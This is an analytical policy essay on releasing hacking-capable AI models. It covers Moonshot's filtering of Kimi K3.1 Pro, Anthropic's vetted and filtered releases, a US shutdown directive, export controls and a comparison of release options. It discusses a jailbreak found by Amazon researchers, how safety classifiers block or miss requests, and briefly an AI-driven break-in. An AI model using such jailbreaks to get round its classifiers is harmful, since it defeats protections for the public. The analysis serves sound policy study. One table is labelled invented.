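Even capable states use public tools. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American officials linked the break-ins, which used Artex, to hackers with ties to China. Such hackers presumably have good tools of their own, but a public one may be cheaper, and its use does not immediately point to one country. The case therefore suggests that states can benefit from a tool's publication even if they could have built it themselves. It is not evidence about open weights in particular, since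 Artex also works with closed models.

A theft also changes the case for publishing. If a hostile state already has the model, publishing it adds nothing to the first row of the table. It would add $225 million of harm from criminals and individuals, and give every defender the same model as the thief. Large enough benefits could justify publication, but giving the model privately to defenders would provide much of the same protection without helping criminals.

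### What "unacceptable" requires

A release can be risky without being unacceptable, so the argument also needs a rule for deciding how much risk is too much. At least three rules are possible, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

A threshold sets a limit on risk in advance. For example, a developer might promise not to publish any model that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing more than 1,000 people by over 0.1 percentage points. This makes the limit harder to relax when a company is eager to publish. But someone has to choose the number, and a strict limit ignores the benefits of release, however large they are.

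Tse and colleagues propose thresholds for open-weight models but give no numbers. They would judge what the model can do after a skilled adversary has retrained it, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could cope. If the danger exceeds what society can absorb, the developer should suspend the release. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer can begin with limited access. The thresholds would be lower than for closed models because the developer has little control over an open-weight model after publication.

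Under this approach, the same model could be unacceptable in April and acceptable in October, after defenders had fixed the flaws it could find. That fits the Mythos case well. The approach's weakness is that it depends so heavily on judgement. Tse and colleagues include staff of Z.ai, which decides whether to publish its own models. A developer with a product to launch might overestimate society's resilience.

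An expected-value test compares the added harm with the added benefits and permits the release if the benefits are larger. This works fairly well for hacking, because attacks are frequent and investigators can count them and estimate the losses. In late 2026, however, they still lacked the most important number, the count of attacks that happened only because open weights were available. The test works badly for biology, because a guess about one very unlikely event can reverse the result. It also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it could approve a release that saves software companies $1 billion but costs hospital patients $500 million.

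Under a precautionary rule, if there is a credible chance of severe and irreversible harm, the developer must show that a release is safe enough before publishing. The rule is most persuasive for biology, where the first evidence of harm could be a pandemic. But if it were applied to every possible harm, it would also forbid keeping models closed, since that could leave a few companies or governments with dangerous power.

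A narrower version avoids this contradiction by applying only to irreversible choices. The developer keeps the weights private for now because it can still publish them later. It also has to say what evidence would end the wait, such as outside tests of a retrained copy or a certain share of hospitals installing the necessary fixes. Otherwise, a temporary precaution would become a permanent ban that nobody had argued for.

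## The trade-off between capability and security

A developer that decides not to publish a model at full strength can weaken it, limit who uses it or delay releasing the weights. Each choice has a drawback, and people tend to call all three drawbacks "the trade-off between capability and security". They are separate trade-offs, and a technique that eases one may not help with the others.

### Three trade-offs with one name

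A developer can make a model safer by making it less capable, for example by leaving hacking out of its training. The model is then less useful to everyone who would have used that skill, including people who defend networks.

A developer can instead keep the model's full capabilities and either give fewer people access or monitor users more closely. Restricting access prevents some people from using the model, while closer monitoring reduces users' privacy.

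Stronger protection for the weights can also slow the developer's own research. Customers may never notice this slowdown, because its effect is to delay new models and discoveries.

Better techniques can reduce all of these drawbacks, but under different conditions. Weakening a model does little harm to its usefulness if the dangerous skill is separate from the useful ones. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data did not noticeably reduce the general knowledge of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Restricting access does little to hinder honest users if the host can tell them from dishonest ones. Guarding the weights does little to hinder research if researchers can run their experiments without being able to copy the file.

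### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and measured the effect. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had risen steadily as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking, Maier reports. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks it rewarded the model for solving. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

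The company then compared the model with a version trained without these cuts. Each test task involved a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose, with the usual defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

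| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

### What the filtering bought

Without the cuts, the new model would have beaten Kimi K3 by 57.2 points. The cuts took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the improvement, but doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

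Which of these figures matters more depends on the attacker. A spy who has to exploit one particular flaw would fail twice as often with the published model as with the unfiltered one. A criminal who can choose between two flaws needs only one success and, if the two results were independent, would get it about 96% of the time with the published model and 99% with the unfiltered one.

The comparison with DeepSeek's model is more favourable to Moonshot. The published version scored below DeepSeek's existing open-weight model, while the unfiltered version would have set a new open-weight record on this test. By preventing that, the filtering lowered the release's marginal risk. However, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on its new simulated networks. Long attacks on such networks also depend on planning and general programming skills, which Moonshot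 had deliberately left intact.

An adversary could probably undo much of the filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and the 90.5% score shows what such training can achieve with the security material left in. A state or a large company could collect similar exercises and add them back, though an individual probably couldn't.

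AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so the rule would allow an open-weight model to be as good at hacking as anything on sale. In its defence, Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The rule therefore sets a delay but no upper limit, so Moonshot can publish more dangerous weights as closed models improve.

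Ordinary users seem to lose little from the filtering. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Comparing it with the unfiltered version on the same test would be a fairer measure, but the comparison Maier describes covers only hacking. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, but the removed material would have made the model better at this defensive work.

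The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's low score might instead be due to distillation. If Kimi K3 was trained partly on the output of American models whose filters block hacking, that output would have included few answers about hacking. Any such weakness lasted only until Moonshot's next round of training.

### How vetted access to Mythos works

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic released one model under two names on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defending computer systems. What a user could do therefore depended on their account, and Anthropic did not have to remove hacking skills from the weights.

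Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block it if it looks like help with a cyberattack. A classifier can be more or less strict. These numbers are invented:

| Classifier | Harmful requests blocked | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient setting | 80% | 0.1% |
| Strict setting | 99% | 2% |
| Better classifier | 99% | 0.1% |

A stricter classifier setting stops more attackers but also annoys more honest users. A better classifier avoids this trade-off. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be very strict, knowing they would block many harmless requests. Blocking these requests creates a useful safety margin, because a user who gets slightly past the filter usually still reaches only harmless material.

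No classifier can always distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones by their wording alone. A request to find flaws in a power company's software could come from the company or from a gang that wants to extort it. Vetting addresses this by checking who is making the request, but it takes time and staff and tends to favour large organisations over the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

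Tighter control can also weaken confidentiality. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study misuse, and acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital that accepts the policy, for example, has to trust the host with its questions for those 30 days.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

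Three days after the release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night and left its older models running.

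| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The directive arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time; Anthropic shuts down both models |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls, 18 days after imposing them |
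| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, and Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to a less capable model.

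*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms on which Lutnick withdrew the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result "a fragile truce".

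### Was the shutdown justified?

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). The letter's legal grounds included the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the technology. A good argument for acting quickly is that a shutdown, unlike a successful attack, is reversible. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills at once.

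Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique gave access to no special capability, since every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, this jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its test did not address whether a minor gap in the filter was a sign of larger ones. But testers had already spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

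Kessler said that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed such risks. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department's own experts may therefore have thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate, though they may have reached this view only after the directive.

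The breadth of the order is harder to defend than its speed. It took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it for defence, and more than 100 security researchers objected to the ban, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for a licence requirement that covers all foreigners regardless of country or purpose. The law firm also notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

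Members of both parties also criticised the procedure. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that major policies were being made through private letters to single companies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process.

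On the public evidence, the Amazon report alone did not justify a worldwide shutdown. The government may have had other evidence that it kept secret.

Customers abroad learned that they could lose access to a model even when its host was neither compromised nor hostile, because a government compelled Anthropic to stop serving them. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. The directive would not have affected a company in Paris that ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

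The government also gained influence over who receives new models. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners in late June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the controls as part of an ad hoc system of regulation.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

Filters on hosted models hindered defenders during the July break-in at Hugging Face. To understand the intruder's logs, Hugging Face had to submit large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of attack code to an AI model. It first tried leading hosted models, but their providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the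 analysis did not send the stolen credentials mentioned in the logs outside Hugging Face's systems.

The safeguards slowed the defenders but not the intruder. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. It did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

Vetted access could meet much of the same need. A provider could check security teams in advance and relax the filters on their accounts, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5. Hugging Face would then have had a stronger model than GLM-5.2, and no developer would have had to publish anything.

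This is a good reply for organisations that plan ahead, but many small ones will not have applied before an attack starts. Those that do apply would still have to send their logs to another company. In July, Hugging Face might have sent its logs to OpenAI without knowing that OpenAI's models had carried out the break-in. A team relying on Mythos 5 would have lost access without warning on 12 June.

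GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was good enough for the investigation. The episode therefore supports having capable open-weight models more than it supports publishing the most capable ones immediately.

### Guarded weights and slower research

The upper levels of RAND's security scale deny most of a developer's staff access to the weights. No AI company seems to have published a measurement of how much this slows research. If, for example, a researcher waits a day for permission to use the weights before each three-day experiment, the team completes 25% fewer experiments. If software approved routine requests within an hour, the reduction would be about 1%. Unusual experiments would probably still need a person's approval, and those may be the most valuable ones.

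Under the June directive, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's newest models until the department exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading of the directive, other companies might need licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems.

Barring foreign employees from accessing model weights could stop one of them from passing the weights to another state. But nationality doesn't reliably predict loyalty, and a citizen can also be bribed. Software that prevents anyone from copying the weights protects against both risks without excluding anyone from the research. If only one developer accepts long delays for the sake of security, it may fall behind a less careful rival, whose model would then be both the most capable and the easiest to steal.

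### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it combined a two-week hold on the weights with vetted access. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios, and open-source maintainers could request a scan of their code. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

At the rate Mozilla reached in April with Mythos Preview, a well-prepared team could fix about 200 bugs during a two-week delay. The fixes then have to reach users, and a Windows update can take 11 days to be fully installed across a company's computers. At that pace, a flaw would have to be fixed by the third day to be closed everywhere by the end of the delay. Most flaws that the partners found in the second week would still be open.

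The two-week delay also added only 7% to 12% to the four to seven months that attackers already wait for an open-weight model to match a closed one at hacking.

Z.ai planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. The work on safeguards probably achieved little, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Finding and fixing flaws has a more lasting effect. There seems to be no public count of the flaws that Z.ai's partners fixed during the two weeks, so the benefit is unknown.

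Withholding GLM-5.3's weights for longer would have given defenders more time, but it would also have kept the model from honest users, and a competitor might have published something similar first. Even a year's delay would not help with flaws that programmers introduce later. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 attacked versions of Firefox that were released after its weights.

### What export controls can reach

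A licence requirement works only if someone can refuse the export. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

A government can easily cut off access to a hosted model because one company answers every request. Fable 5 became unavailable worldwide in an evening after a single letter from Washington. Access to advanced chips is also easy to restrict, because few companies make them and a large data centre is hard to hide. Once a model's files are published, however, a government can't withdraw them from people who have already downloaded them. This was true of Kimi K2.7, which by Anthropic's account could write the same attack demonstration as Fable 5.

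According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an extension of US chip controls in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips that they could not import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

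The rule cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could delay its successors, giving defenders more time. It is less likely to stop people from using existing models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

China proposed its own controls in October. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. According to a second AsiaOne article, the draft does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American directive shows that a government can control such hosted access. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

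A government has the most power over a file before the developer uploads it. China could forbid Moonshot or Z.ai to publish a particular model, just as the United States could forbid an American company. Neither can do much about weights that a developer in the other country has already published.

### The release options compared

Developers often combine options. Moonshot, for instance, offered hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for about 12 days before its planned release of the filtered weights.

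| Option | What it protects | What it costs | Which host to trust | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The weights, and the public from misuse by outsiders | Outsiders get no benefit and can't examine the model; strict security slows research | The developer and its data centre | Yes, by widening access later |
| Vetted access, as with Mythos 5 | The public from most attackers, while defenders get a head start | Smaller defenders may miss out; vetting takes time and staff | The developer, its data centre and the partners who hold accounts | Yes, but partners keep what they have learned |
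| Public hosted access with filters, as with Fable 5 | The weights, and the public from much misuse | Filters block some honest work; the host can read users' questions; rivals can distil the answers | The developer and any other inference provider | Yes, within hours, except for answers already given |
| Weights licensed to chosen hosts | Customers' data, if they run the model themselves | Each copy is another target for thieves | Every host that holds a copy | Only if every host deletes its copy |
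| Publication after a delay, as with GLM-5.3 | Systems whose owners install fixes in time | Honest users wait; attackers get the model at the end | The developer and its partners during the delay, then the repository | Only before publication |
| Publication of a filtered model, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro | The public from part of the dangerous skill | Defenders lose that skill too; a skilled adversary may restore it | The developer to filter as promised, and the repository to supply the right file | No |
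| Immediate publication at full strength | Users' privacy and their continued access | Attackers get the full model at once | The repository, for the download; none afterwards for users with their own machines | No |
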